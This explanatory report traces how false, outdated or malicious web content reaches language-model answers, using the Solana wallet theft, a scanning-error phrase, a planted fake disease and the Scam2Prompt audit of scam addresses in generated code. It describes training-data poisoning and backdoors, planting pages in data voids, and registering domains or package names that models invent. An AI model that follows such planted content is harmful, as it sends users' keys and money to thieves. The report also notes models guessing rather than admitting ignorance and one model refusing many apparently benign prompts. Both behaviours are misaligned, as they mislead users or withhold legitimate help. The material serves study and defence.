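# Contaminated data as a cause of wrong and unsafe answers from language models

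## How bad data reaches a model's answers

A large language model generates text, including computer code, by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, and many current systems also search the web while they answer. Both sources contain false, outdated, insecure or malicious content, including pages that criminals put up to trick people. This report calls such content contamination, whether it got there by accident or on purpose. Researchers also use "data contamination" for a different problem, the leaking of test questions into training sets. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes a "decontamination" step that addresses this second problem.

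A wrong answer from a model can be an incorrect date or code that sends a user's savings to a thief. Preventing similar errors requires finding out where the first one came from. It may have come from the training data or from a page the model had just read, or the model may have made up a plausible name that appeared in neither. Taking down a web page helps in only some of these cases.

### Training and retrieval

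Developers build a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which a program runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), the text for that model contains more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It includes source code, technical documentation and material from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI's own crawler gathered more pages between about 2018 and December 2025.

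OpenAI reports that it filters this material for quality and safety and removes duplicates. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Scam2Prompt* that the industry puts scale ahead of verification. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about any one company, because a filter that catches spam may still let through a neatly written page with one bad address.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it does much to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Companies often use the term "post-training" for fine-tuning and related methods. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, describes "substantial post-training" for its current Claude models. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not sharp, and *Olmo 3* describes a "midtraining" stage between them that uses 100 billion selected tokens.

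Post-training reduces some of the errors that models learn in pretraining, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). An obscure error, such as a false address, is probably harder to correct, since trainers can only write examples against errors they know about.

After training, a model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again. Chen and colleagues point out that delisting a harmful page from a search engine does not change a model that has already learned from it. They call such content permanently embedded, which is a little strong because the same paper suggests "unlearning", a targeted change to the weights, as a possible remedy.

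Retrieval fetches web pages or documents at the time of a request and gives them to the model to read, without changing the model's weights. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The system writes search queries, collects results, ranks and selects among them, sometimes over several rounds, and then writes an answer that draws on the selection. A page can therefore affect an answer soon after a search engine indexes it, and it stops doing so once the search no longer returns it.

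### Why prediction favours what is common or uncontested

Pretraining fits the model's probabilities to a collection of text by minimising the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a passage x from the collection.

Suppose a phrase is followed by address A in a share q of its appearances and by address B in the rest. A model that gives A the probability p has an average loss of −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = q. The best predictor therefore gives A a probability of 90% if nine pages in ten give A, and 100% if the phrase appears on only one page and that page gives A. This is true whether or not A is genuine, because the loss depends only on p and q.

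Real models generalise across passages instead of only counting them, so truth might still have an advantage that doesn't depend on how often it appears. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested for this by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. The study measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every false one the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

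Against random errors, the correct solution had a 59% share in a model with 86 million weights and no advantage in smaller ones. Against errors that all followed one false rule, its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across the four model sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Against a false rule constructed differently, however, the correct solution's share was 55.6% in the largest of these models, so consistency alone doesn't determine the result. The study is a single-author preprint about small models and mostly about mathematics, so it is weak evidence about web addresses. The direction of the result is still relevant because a scammer who repeats one address on every page produces a consistent falsehood.

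Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to some hallucinations (plausible falsehoods from a model) even when every training example is true. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used to judge which statements are valid, and its error rate when generating statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when judging them. Where facts follow no pattern, as with the birthdays of little-known people, valid statements are hard to tell from invalid ones, so the model makes errors when generating them too.

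*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links a model's hallucination rate to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data occur once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies, and it gives no minimum error rate for facts that tend to occur more than once.

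Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, but the usual tests favor guessing. Of ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise equal one that says when it doesn't know. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Newer models still guess. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on factual questions without letting it look anything up, and it gave more right answers than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong ones.

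### Error, age and malice

Much contaminated data comes from honest mistakes. Someone writes a tutorial with an error, or answers a forum question with code that works but is insecure, and other people copy it.

Other text was correct at first but is now out of date. When a function turns out to be unsafe or a service moves to a new address, the old instructions stay online and often outnumber the new ones. Harmless text can also become dangerous as it ages. If a company lets a domain lapse and a stranger buys it, every old page that mentions the address now points to a site the stranger controls.

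Poisoning is deliberate contamination meant to change what a model says. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) explains that pretraining is exposed to it because the data comes from the public web, which an attacker can easily alter. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could in principle infiltrate, though the paper notes that there is less research on how practical this is. Some poisoning installs a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a trigger such as a particular phrase is present.

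The definition depends on intent, which is hard to establish. A thief who writes fake documentation may want to fool human developers and never think about crawlers. The text can still enter a training set, and the model's answer will be no safer than if the thief had targeted the model.

### One false address by three routes

In an invented example, a developer asks a model for a script that buys a digital token on Ferrymarket, a trading site with no official programming interface (a published set of addresses and commands that lets other people's programs trade there). The model returns a script whose endpoint, the web address where it sends requests, is on ferrymarket-api, a domain owned by a thief. The script also sends the user's private key, the secret string that gives whoever holds it control of a cryptocurrency wallet. The example is based on a real theft of about $2,500 that Chen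 and colleagues recount.

The model may have produced the script by recall, reproducing something from its training data. Before the developer's request, the thief wrote convincing documentation for the domain and posted it on code-sharing sites and forums. A crawler collected the posts, and the model was pretrained on them. It now continues a request about Ferrymarket the way those posts did, though they may no longer be online.

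Retrieval can produce the same script even when the training data contains nothing about Ferrymarket. The system searches for a way to trade there and finds a page that the thief put up last week. The model then copies the address from that page into the code.

In composition, the model builds a plausible name or address that it may never have seen, so no page has to contain it. Many genuine services put "api" next to their own name, so a model is likely to produce ferrymarket-api whether or not it exists. A thief can guess the same name and buy the domain in advance, or ask a few models the question and register the domains they give.

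Software packages are open to the same trick. A package is ready-made code that a developer installs by name from a registry, a public catalogue such as npm or PyPI. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that name and get code onto the machine of anyone who then follows the advice.

The routes can also combine. A model may guess the name and then search for it, and the thief's page will seem to confirm the guess.

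### Where no good page exists

Ferrymarket's missing interface is an example of a data void, which *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines as a search term for which the relevant material is scarce, absent or deeply problematic. One of the paper's examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place of roughly 500 people in Texas. The front page of results for it on Bing and Google consisted mostly of pages that weather, directory and property services generate automatically for every town. Anyone who wrote new pages containing the town's name and did a little search engine optimisation could have reached that front page. The same effort would achieve nothing for "basketball", because a bad page would have to compete with countless good ones.

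The gap in the data is especially hard to fill when a service has no interface. The correct answer is that none exists, but companies seldom publish a page about a product they do not offer. The false address may therefore be the only answer in the training data, which is the case q = 1 in the calculation above. It may also be the only relevant result in a web search. If the model makes up an address, its training data contains no real one to replace the guess.

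Guerra and colleagues tested the search case directly by publishing one page of their own for each of 56 such gaps and asking three web-searching models related questions. Material from their pages appeared in 31% of the responses. They also note that a fluent written answer hides a warning sign that users might notice on a conventional results page, which would show an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums and no reputable sources.

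Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting the bad page does little on its own, because new malicious content can easily replace it unless someone supplies good content. For Ferrymarket, that would mean a plain official statement that no interface exists.

### Telling the routes apart

The developer whose wallet was emptied sees the same script however the bad data reached the model's answer, so evidence of the route has to come from elsewhere. Much of that evidence depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

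| Evidence | Recall | Retrieval | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search log | No search returned the address | A search returned the address | No search returned the address |
| Date of the domain's registration | Normally before the knowledge cutoff | Normally before the request | Any date, or never |
| Search of the training set | Address present | Present or absent | Normally absent |

A search log, where one exists, is the most direct of these. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT's interface reveals its detailed internal search queries, and they reported this to OpenAI as a vulnerability because an attacker could also use the information. The links under an answer are less reliable. In about 1% of cases in their study, the answer included material from the planted page without linking to it.

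An investigator can also repeat the request with search switched off. If the address still appears, the model can produce it without retrieval, though this doesn't prove that it skipped retrieval the first time. Chen and colleagues left search tools out of their audit, which rules out retrieval but doesn't show whether the model recalled an address or composed it.

Dates help with that, but they don't always settle it. If somebody first registered the domain well after the cutoff, recall is unlikely. But a lapsed domain that changes hands can carry a new registration date while old pages about its honest former owner remain in the training data. The cutoff is also not always a single date. OpenAI gives December 2025 as the approximate end of its own crawl for GPT-5.5 and February 2026 as the latest date for some of the data. Anthropic (2026), in its summary of training content for Claude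 Opus 5, gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026.

Researchers can also reason from a model's answers back to its training data. Chen and colleagues found that models produced scam addresses missing from the scam databases the team used. Because the models' training cutoffs were all before August 2024, the team inferred that the sites had probably been active for more than a year. This inference is sound if the models recalled the addresses, but if a model made one up and a scammer registered it later, the site could be much newer.

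Searching the training set would give better evidence, but outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models. OpenAI names Common Crawl but describes its other sources only in broad classes such as "technical repositories". Anyone can search Common Crawl, and a match there shows that the address was available for training, though a filter may have removed the page first. Openly documented models are easier to examine. *Olmo 3*, for example, gives the full composition of its midtraining data.

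Even a match in the actual training set doesn't prove that a model recalled a name, because the model could have composed a name that also happens to be in its data. The doubt is greater when the name is easy to guess. With search off, a model could have either recalled or composed ferrymarket-api. An address with a random-looking string of letters and digits in the middle is very hard to guess, so if the same string is in the training data, the model much more likely recalled it.

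## Errors traced back to a source

The theft behind the Ferrymarket example happened in November 2024. Several security firms, journalists and researchers disagree about how a criminal's address got into ChatGPT's answer.

### The Solana theft

The victim, a trader who posts on X as r_cky0, wanted a program to buy a token on pump.fun. Anyone can use the site to create and trade "memecoins", or joke currencies, on the Solana blockchain, a public record of who owns which tokens. Slides that Chen and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference reproduce his conversation with ChatGPT. He asked for a Python script to buy the token, and ChatGPT wrote one for Ethereum, a different blockchain. After he corrected it, ChatGPT wrote a general script for transferring tokens on Solana. Neither script contained anything malicious.

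A user told ChatGPT that his script had to buy from pump.fun. Pump.fun had no official trading interface, but ChatGPT's next script sent a purchase request to an endpoint on solanaapis, a domain that belonged to a thief. The request included the user's private key, for which the code had a placeholder and a comment to replace it with the real one.

Chen and colleagues explain that an honest service does not need the user's private key. The user's own computer signs the transaction with it, and the service receives only the signature, which anyone can check against the matching public key.

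The script failed at first because of programming errors, and the victim went back to ChatGPT several times to fix them. When it ran, it sent his key to the thief, who took about $2,500 in cryptocurrency within 30 minutes. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a short news report, he had used his main wallet and later said that it's easy to make mistakes in a hurry.

The thieves had posted documentation for solanaapis on the code-sharing site GitHub, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the blogging site Medium, and Postman, a platform for working with programming interfaces. Chen and colleagues point out that its wording closely matched the victim's request, since it offered a way to buy tokens from pump.fun on Solana. Honest companies also offered interfaces to pump.fun, but theirs took more programming to use.

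The victim reported a fraudulent repository (a folder of shared code) to GitHub, which soon removed it. But in August 2025 Chen and colleagues found the scam site still running, at a .net address instead of its old .com one.

### Training data or a web search?

Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, called the theft an "AI poisoning attack". Azuma (2024) reported his view in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* and concluded that the model had probably learned the address in training. The heise report also treated poisoned training data as the cause. Another security firm, Scam Sniffer, agreed and pointed to a GitHub user named solanaapisdev who had created several repositories in the preceding months.

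CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* repeated these claims, but its editors added a note contradicting them. A screenshot of the conversation shows a "sources" section, so ChatGPT appears to have searched the web. If so, it could have copied the address from a page it had just read.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) had announced the search feature on 31 October, three weeks earlier. ChatGPT could search without being asked, so the victim's answer could have been based on a search. A Sources button below such answers opened a list of references. At first only paying customers and people from a waiting list had access, so he was presumably one of them.

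Dates provide a check that doesn't depend on the screenshot. Yu said the fraudulent domain was about two months old, so it would have been registered around September 2024. ChatGPT's search feature ran on a version of GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues list that model's cutoff as October 2023, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI dropped new GPT-4o, won't say what changed* reported the same month for an earlier version in ChatGPT.

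OpenAI's release notes give a slightly later cutoff for GPT-4o, November 2023. The company updated the model for paying users on 20 November 2024, the day before the victim's post, but did not move the cutoff to June 2024 until 29 January 2025, so the earlier cutoff still applied when he ran the script. It is not certain that he used GPT-4o, because BornCity's *ChatGPT* (2024), a blog post on the theft, identifies the model only as "ChatGPT 4.0".

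Pump.fun was barely older than the cutoff. Know Your Meme dates its domain to 19 September 2023, and *Pump.fun, Crypto's '4chan,' Attracts Iggy Azalea and 1 Million Memecoins* (Shen, 2024) dates its launch to January 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Pump.fun's owners create its domain |
| October or November 2023 | GPT-4o's training data ends |
| January 2024 | Pump.fun opens |
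| About September 2024 | Someone registers the solanaapis domain |
| 31 October 2024 | OpenAI adds web search to ChatGPT |
| 21 November 2024 | The victim reports the theft |
| 29 January 2025 | OpenAI moves GPT-4o's cutoff to June 2024 |

GPT-4o is very unlikely to have recalled the solanaapis domain from its training data, which ended about ten months before the domain appeared. The repositories in Scam Sniffer's evidence were created in the months before the theft, which was also too late for GPT-4o's pretraining.

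Even if the domain had an earlier owner, that wouldn't make the training explanation plausible, because pages from before the cutoff could hardly have documented how to trade on a platform that hadn't opened. OpenAI could conceivably have used newer data in fine-tuning, but nobody has produced evidence that such data contained the address.

It is harder to rule out that ChatGPT made up the address, but it most likely found the address by searching the web. The victim had supplied the words "Solana" and "pump.fun", and a model could easily have put "apis" after "Solana". A thief could have asked ChatGPT for a similar script, seen the invented address and registered it. But ChatGPT had apparently searched the web, and the thief's documentation offered just what the victim had asked for. Retrieval therefore explains the answer without a lucky guess by either the model or the thief.

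The evidence that ChatGPT retrieved the address from the web is still incomplete. A sources section shows that ChatGPT searched, but not that the address was on one of the pages it found. OpenAI's search records could settle the question. Azuma reported that the company had not yet replied to the victim as of 22 November.

Chen and colleagues use the theft to introduce their audit of what models absorb in training. The theft is an awkward example because the cutoff in their table is earlier than the domain's registration, and their account doesn't discuss the sources section. However, the audit's results don't depend on the theft, because the team tested its models without search tools.

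If the address came from a search, the thieves needed only a few weeks and a listing in the search results, and they may not have been targeting chatbots.

The same request might now lead to the same theft even with search switched off. The solanaapis documentation was still online in 2025, and Chen and colleagues list a cutoff of March 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A model with a cutoff that late could have learned the solanaapis address in training.

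### A phrase from a bad scan

"Solanaapis" is weak evidence of copying because it is easy to guess. A rarer string can be stronger evidence. Let c be the probability that a model copying from some source would produce a given string, and g the probability that a model inventing an answer would produce it. Seeing the string multiplies the odds that the model copied it rather than invented it by c/g. If, for example, one in fifty invented Solana addresses were solanaapis, the factor could be at most 50. For a string that a model would make up once in a million answers, it could be as high as a million.

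The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, although electron microscopy is a real technique and "vegetative" is a real word in biology. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The pages had parallel columns, and the process that turned the scans into text joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

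The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" turned up again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a separate error. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard method. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

To find out which models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase. Two earlier models, GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. In GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. The error persisted in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

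This test separates training from retrieval much better than anything in the Solana case, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were continuing text from their weights alone, with no search results to copy from. The older models also give a rough idea of g. They received the same snippets and did not produce the phrase, so the snippets alone do not lead every model to it.

The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-3 is more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and a small model might not retain a phrase that was in its training data. Kevin Witzenberger, one of the researchers, says in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that the difference between the models shows roughly when the contamination happened. That is true only if the older models would have reproduced the phrase had it been in their training data.

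There is strong evidence that the models recalled the phrase from their training data, but nobody knows exactly which text it came from. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is public about the models' training sets and named Common Crawl as the most likely origin, which would explain why models from two competing companies share the error. Comparing training sets can't identify the page, though, and GPT-3 could have learned the phrase from a 1950s scan, from one of the Iranian papers or from copies of either.

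News coverage can't explain the later results, because GPT-4o's training data ended in June 2024 at the latest. Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* dates a detailed investigation by Retraction Watch, a site that follows problems in scientific publishing, to February 2025. GPT-4o could have learned the phrase from papers published in the early 2020s, some of which may contain text from a chatbot.

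It is unclear how much of the phrase's spread AI caused. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, which is consistent with authors pasting in text from chatbots. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* treats it as a possible sign of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Paper mills can copy from one another, and mistranslation can produce the phrase without a language model. The completion test shows that models could have supplied the phrase, but not that they did so in any of the 22 papers.

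### A disease planted in preprints

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a false term that could be traced and published it herself, whereas Snoswell and colleagues had to reconstruct the history of an accident. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team began in early 2024 with two Medium posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer-reviewed. The posts and preprints described "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens for too long and rubbing the eyes.

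The team made the hoax easy for a careful reader to spot. In *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*, published in *Nature*, Osmanovic Thunström says she chose a name no doctor should believe, because "mania" is a psychiatric term and no eye condition would be called that. The papers' lead author has a name that translates as "lying loser" and works at a made-up university in a made-up city.

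Chatbots repeated false claims about bixonimania, a disease invented to test whether they would. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, names ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The Slop's *Researchers invented fake disease, AI believed every word* reports that within weeks Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini advised users to see an eye doctor, and the AI search service Perplexity said that one person in 90,000 had it. The Slop is a minor site, so these details deserve some caution.

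An invented name is an excellent marker of contamination, but only if the chatbot produces it unprompted. Someone who asks "What is bixonimania?" has already supplied the word, and a model with no data about it may still treat it as a disease because it sounds like one, and make up the rest. The evidence is much stronger if a user describes sore, discoloured eyelids and the chatbot supplies the name. Details that appear only in the fake papers would also help, as would a control, such as asking the same chatbots about a second invented disease that nobody has published. If they describe that one just as confidently, their answers about the first are weak evidence of contamination.

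Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 could serve as a small test of this kind. The system copied the figure if the preprints gave it, but if they gave no rate, the system invented the number and added it to retrieved information about the disease.

For some answers, dates can show whether a model learned about the disease in training or read about it during a search, although the name can't. AI Central, a newsletter, wrote that AI training pipelines had taken in the fake papers along with real medical literature. Training can't explain anything GPT-4o wrote about bixonimania in 2024, because its training data still ended in November 2023, before the team published anything about the disease. For the other chatbots, a gap of a few weeks between publication and answer also suggests retrieval, since developers need far longer than that to train and release a new model.

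Answers from 2025 onwards could have drawn on the preprints through either training data or web search. From January 2025, GPT-4o's training data ran to June 2024, late enough to include them. Asking about the symptoms with search switched off would help to tell the two routes apart.

The marker also became less useful as other people repeated it. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints as real sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. The Slop says the journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* had contacted it. Until then, a chatbot could have learned about the disease from a peer-reviewed article, and anyone who traced the error only to that article would have missed the original hoax.

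Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease* reports that Osmanovic Thunström suspects some researchers use AI-generated references without reading the papers. It also reports that some chatbots' answers now cast doubt on the term. Their later training data may have covered the hoax, or they may have found news stories about it in a search, and a corrected answer alone doesn't show which.

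### From cases to rates

The Solana theft is one well-documented case, and it is enough to show that a user can run code that gives away his private key, even after several rounds of debugging in which he could have noticed the problem.

The reports on the theft don't give the number of bad answers or the number of requests that could have led to one, so they can't be used to calculate how often this happens. Azuma reported more than $100,000 in a wallet that probably belonged to the thief, while BornCity gave a figure of up to $75,000. It is unclear from either amount how many people lost money through a chatbot, because victims could have found the fake documentation on their own.

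AI Central describes a viral thread that claimed ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. That figure was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions of any kind ChatGPT receives in a day.

The cases people trace are also unrepresentative. The Solana victim knew within half an hour that something was wrong, and "vegetative electron microscopy" looks strange enough for a reader to search for it. Most contaminated answers probably have neither an early sign of trouble nor an odd phrase to search for. An insecure function from an old tutorial looks like ordinary code and may run for years before anyone exploits it. Even then, thousands of pages may contain the same lines, with nothing to link the answer to any one of them.

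Counting traced cases will therefore miss most of the harm, and there is no way to tell how much it misses. To measure how often a model gives harmful answers, someone has to give it a large, known set of requests and check every answer, as Chen and colleagues did for scam addresses.

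## Audits of deployed models for scam addresses

Chen and colleagues at the University of Toronto built an automated audit called Scam2Prompt to learn whether the Solana theft was a rare accident. It turns known scam pages into programming requests, gives those requests to models that can't search the web, and checks every web address in the resulting code. In the main audit, about 4% of programs contained an address that a security service flagged as malicious. On a smaller set of harder requests, newer models wrote such an address 13% to 47% of the time.

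The team concludes that scammers' pages have contaminated the models' training data on a large scale. The audit is good evidence that models write dangerous addresses, but much weaker evidence about where the addresses come from, because a model could have composed many of them from words in the request.

### From scam page to program

The team started with two blocklists, which are lists of fraudulent addresses. MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, runs one called eth-phishing-detect, which held 187,555 addresses. The other, from the security company PhishFort, held 119,828 and also covered areas such as finance and healthcare. Many of the listed sites had disappeared, but the team's crawler found 28,570 pages that still loaded and had text it could read.

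Three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, then read the text of these pages and wrote 265,114 prompts for another model to answer. Their instructions were to write coding requests "most likely to direct" a language model to the page they had read. The prompts had to include several of the page's own keywords, on the assumption that many other websites offered something similar or better.

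The same three models and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program for nearly every prompt, just over a million programs in total. Software extracted the addresses and sent them to three checking services, ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. The team counted a program as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

Treating an address as a scam when only one service flags it catches more scams but also produces more false alarms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate site can stay on a list for a while after its owner has recovered it from hackers. The services are also not fully independent of the lists the audit began with. In the paper's worked example, ChainPatrol flagged the address GPT-4o produced because eth-phishing-detect listed it.

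### Rates in the main audit

On average across twelve pairings of a model that wrote prompts with a model that wrote code, 4.24% of programs contained a malicious address. Rates ranged from 3.19%, for DeepSeek-V3 answering Llama's prompts, to 5.94%, for GPT-4o answering GPT-4o-mini's prompts.

The rate varied more with the model that wrote the prompts than with the model that wrote the code. All three prompt-writing models worked from the same pages, but GPT-4o's rate was 3.54% on prompts from Llama and 5.94% on those from GPT-4o-mini. The 4.24% figure therefore depends heavily on how the request is worded.

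The team normally set the models to always pick the most likely next token. When it allowed more randomness, the two OpenAI models still wrote a malicious address in 4.19% to 5.09% of programs. These percentages understate how unreliable the addresses were, because at most 39% of the programs in those runs contained any web address. About 12% to 14% of the addresses in those programs were malicious.

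Some of the malicious addresses were on neither of the original blocklists. PhishFort's list had shut down during the research, so the team reported the sites that were still active to MetaMask, whose maintainers confirmed 62 domains as scams and added them to eth-phishing-detect. This is the audit's most convincing result because it doesn't rest on automated flags alone. Before the domains were added, the list would not have protected anyone who ran the code.

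### Seven newer models

Chen and colleagues also built a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts, to compare later models. They started with the 3,150 prompts for which all four models had written a malicious address. Of these prompts, 1,991 named a known scam address or domain. The team kept a random 400 of those and all 1,159 of the others.

Three of the authors then reviewed the 1,559 prompts and removed 182 that didn't need code, such as requests to summarise a page or explain how to open an account. The final benchmark, Innoc2Scam-bench, has 1,377 prompts, and 342 of them name a scam address or domain. About half concern cryptocurrency and related services, and the rest cover subjects such as online shops, travel and personal finance.

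*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a survey of test sets for malicious code, describes an earlier version with 1,559 prompts and rates of 12.7% to 43.8%. The set was that size before the three authors removed any prompts, so their review seems to have changed the results only a little. The survey also notes that the team published no statistic on agreement among human judges.

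The final benchmark tested seven models released in 2025. The table separates refusals from completed programs because a model can lower its rate of malicious code by refusing to write code. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all 1,377 prompts.

| Model | Malicious address | Program with no flagged address | Refusal | Other failure | Malicious share of completed programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
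| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 1.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 67.1% | 1.7% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 56.4% | 8.4% | 1.0% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 55.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 53.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 51.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 47.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes mostly from refusals. On the 637 prompts that all seven models completed, it wrote a malicious address 22.3% of the time and GPT-5 did so 25.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other five models were between 41% and 49%. GPT-5's rate was also low partly because it often answered with paragraphs of text when the prompt called for code.

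Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 40% of the prompts, and it is hard to say whether this is good behaviour. It refused half of the prompts that named a scam address, which seems sensible, but also 37% of those that didn't. Every prompt in the benchmark came from a scam page, so the results can't show how often the same filter would block a developer's question about a legitimate service.

Chen and colleagues warn that the benchmark is a stress test and that its rates don't estimate how often developers encounter scam addresses in everyday work. The 4.24% in the main audit doesn't estimate this either, because its prompts also came from scam pages. If one coding request in a thousand resembled those prompts and no other request produced a scam address, the everyday rate would be about four in 100,000. Nobody knows the real share of such requests, and it is probably much higher among people who trade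 cryptocurrency.

The benchmark is also a poor way to measure progress since 2024. The team chose only prompts for which GPT-4o had written a malicious address, so its original rate was 100% by design. When the team ran GPT-4o again on 21 November 2025, about two months after the main evaluation, the rate was 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. But some drop is to be expected when prompts are chosen because a model failed on them once, and the blocklists may have changed as well. The four worst models of 2025 look about the same as GPT-4o when compared with its 50% rate.

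No one appears to have published a rerun of the audit on models released in 2026. Chen and colleagues still list only the seven 2025 models on the project's website, although they designed the audit so that anyone can rebuild the benchmark from newer scam pages. The rates in the table may be too high or too low for the assistants people use now.

### Copying, guessing and remembering

The paper follows one prompt through the whole audit. The prompt came from a page at yomixio[.]com (the brackets keep the address from working as a link) that advertised a Bitcoin mixer under the name YoMix[.]IO. A mixer shuffles many people's coins together so that outsiders can't easily trace them. GPT-4o-mini used the page's text to write a request for a Python script that mixes Bitcoin through the YoMix[.]IO API, or programming interface.

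All four models wrote programs that send requests to yomix[.]io, at addresses such as api.yomix[.]io and yomix[.]io/api/v1. Chen and colleagues stress that this is a different domain from the one where they found the page. But the prompt contains "YoMix[.]IO", which is already a complete domain name. A model could add "api." to it even if the scam was not in its training data.

GPT-5 refused the request, and the other six newer models built addresses of the same kind. In a comment in its program, Grok labeled the address "assumed" and said the user should verify it in YoMix's documentation. This comment is much more consistent with Grok composing the address than recalling it.

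Another 1,991 prompts supplied the answer even more directly by naming a scam address, so a model whose program contains that address may only have copied it. All four models wrote a malicious program for each of these prompts, which therefore account for 7,964 of the roughly 43,800 malicious programs in the main audit, or 18%. The true share is presumably higher, because the team didn't classify the prompts that led fewer than four models to a scam.

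A model that copies a scam address without a warning has failed its user, although the team accepts that people can disagree about whether it should refuse. This failure is not evidence of contaminated training data.

The benchmark includes 1,035 prompts that name no address. The newer models wrote a malicious address for 13.8% to 48.8% of these, about as often as on the whole benchmark, so copying from the prompt can't explain the high rates.

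But most of these prompts may still contain the scam's brand name. The samples in Chen and colleagues' conference slides all name the brand, asking for code to check in for a flight through Skyroutez, trade on HalkBit and fetch market data from Xotanex. Scammers, like honest businesses, often register their brand name as a domain, so a model that adds a common ending such as ".com" will sometimes produce the scam site's real address. Most wrong guesses are not counted, because no service flags an address that nobody uses. Across 265,000 prompts, even this crude guessing could produce thousands of scam addresses.

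The brand names also make these requests less like the Solana theft. A developer who asks for Skyroutez by name has probably come across the scam already, whereas the Solana victim named only pump.fun, a genuine site. A model does more harm by leading someone from an honest service to a scam than by helping him reach a scam he has already found. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,035 prompts leave out both the scam's brand and its address, which would be useful to know.

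### What dates and model sizes add

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, wrote malicious addresses more often than Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, whose data ran to the summer of 2024. This was true whichever model had written the prompts. If the models were reproducing scam addresses from their training data, those with more recent data should have written more of them, because scam sites tend to be short-lived and the audit used only pages that were still online.

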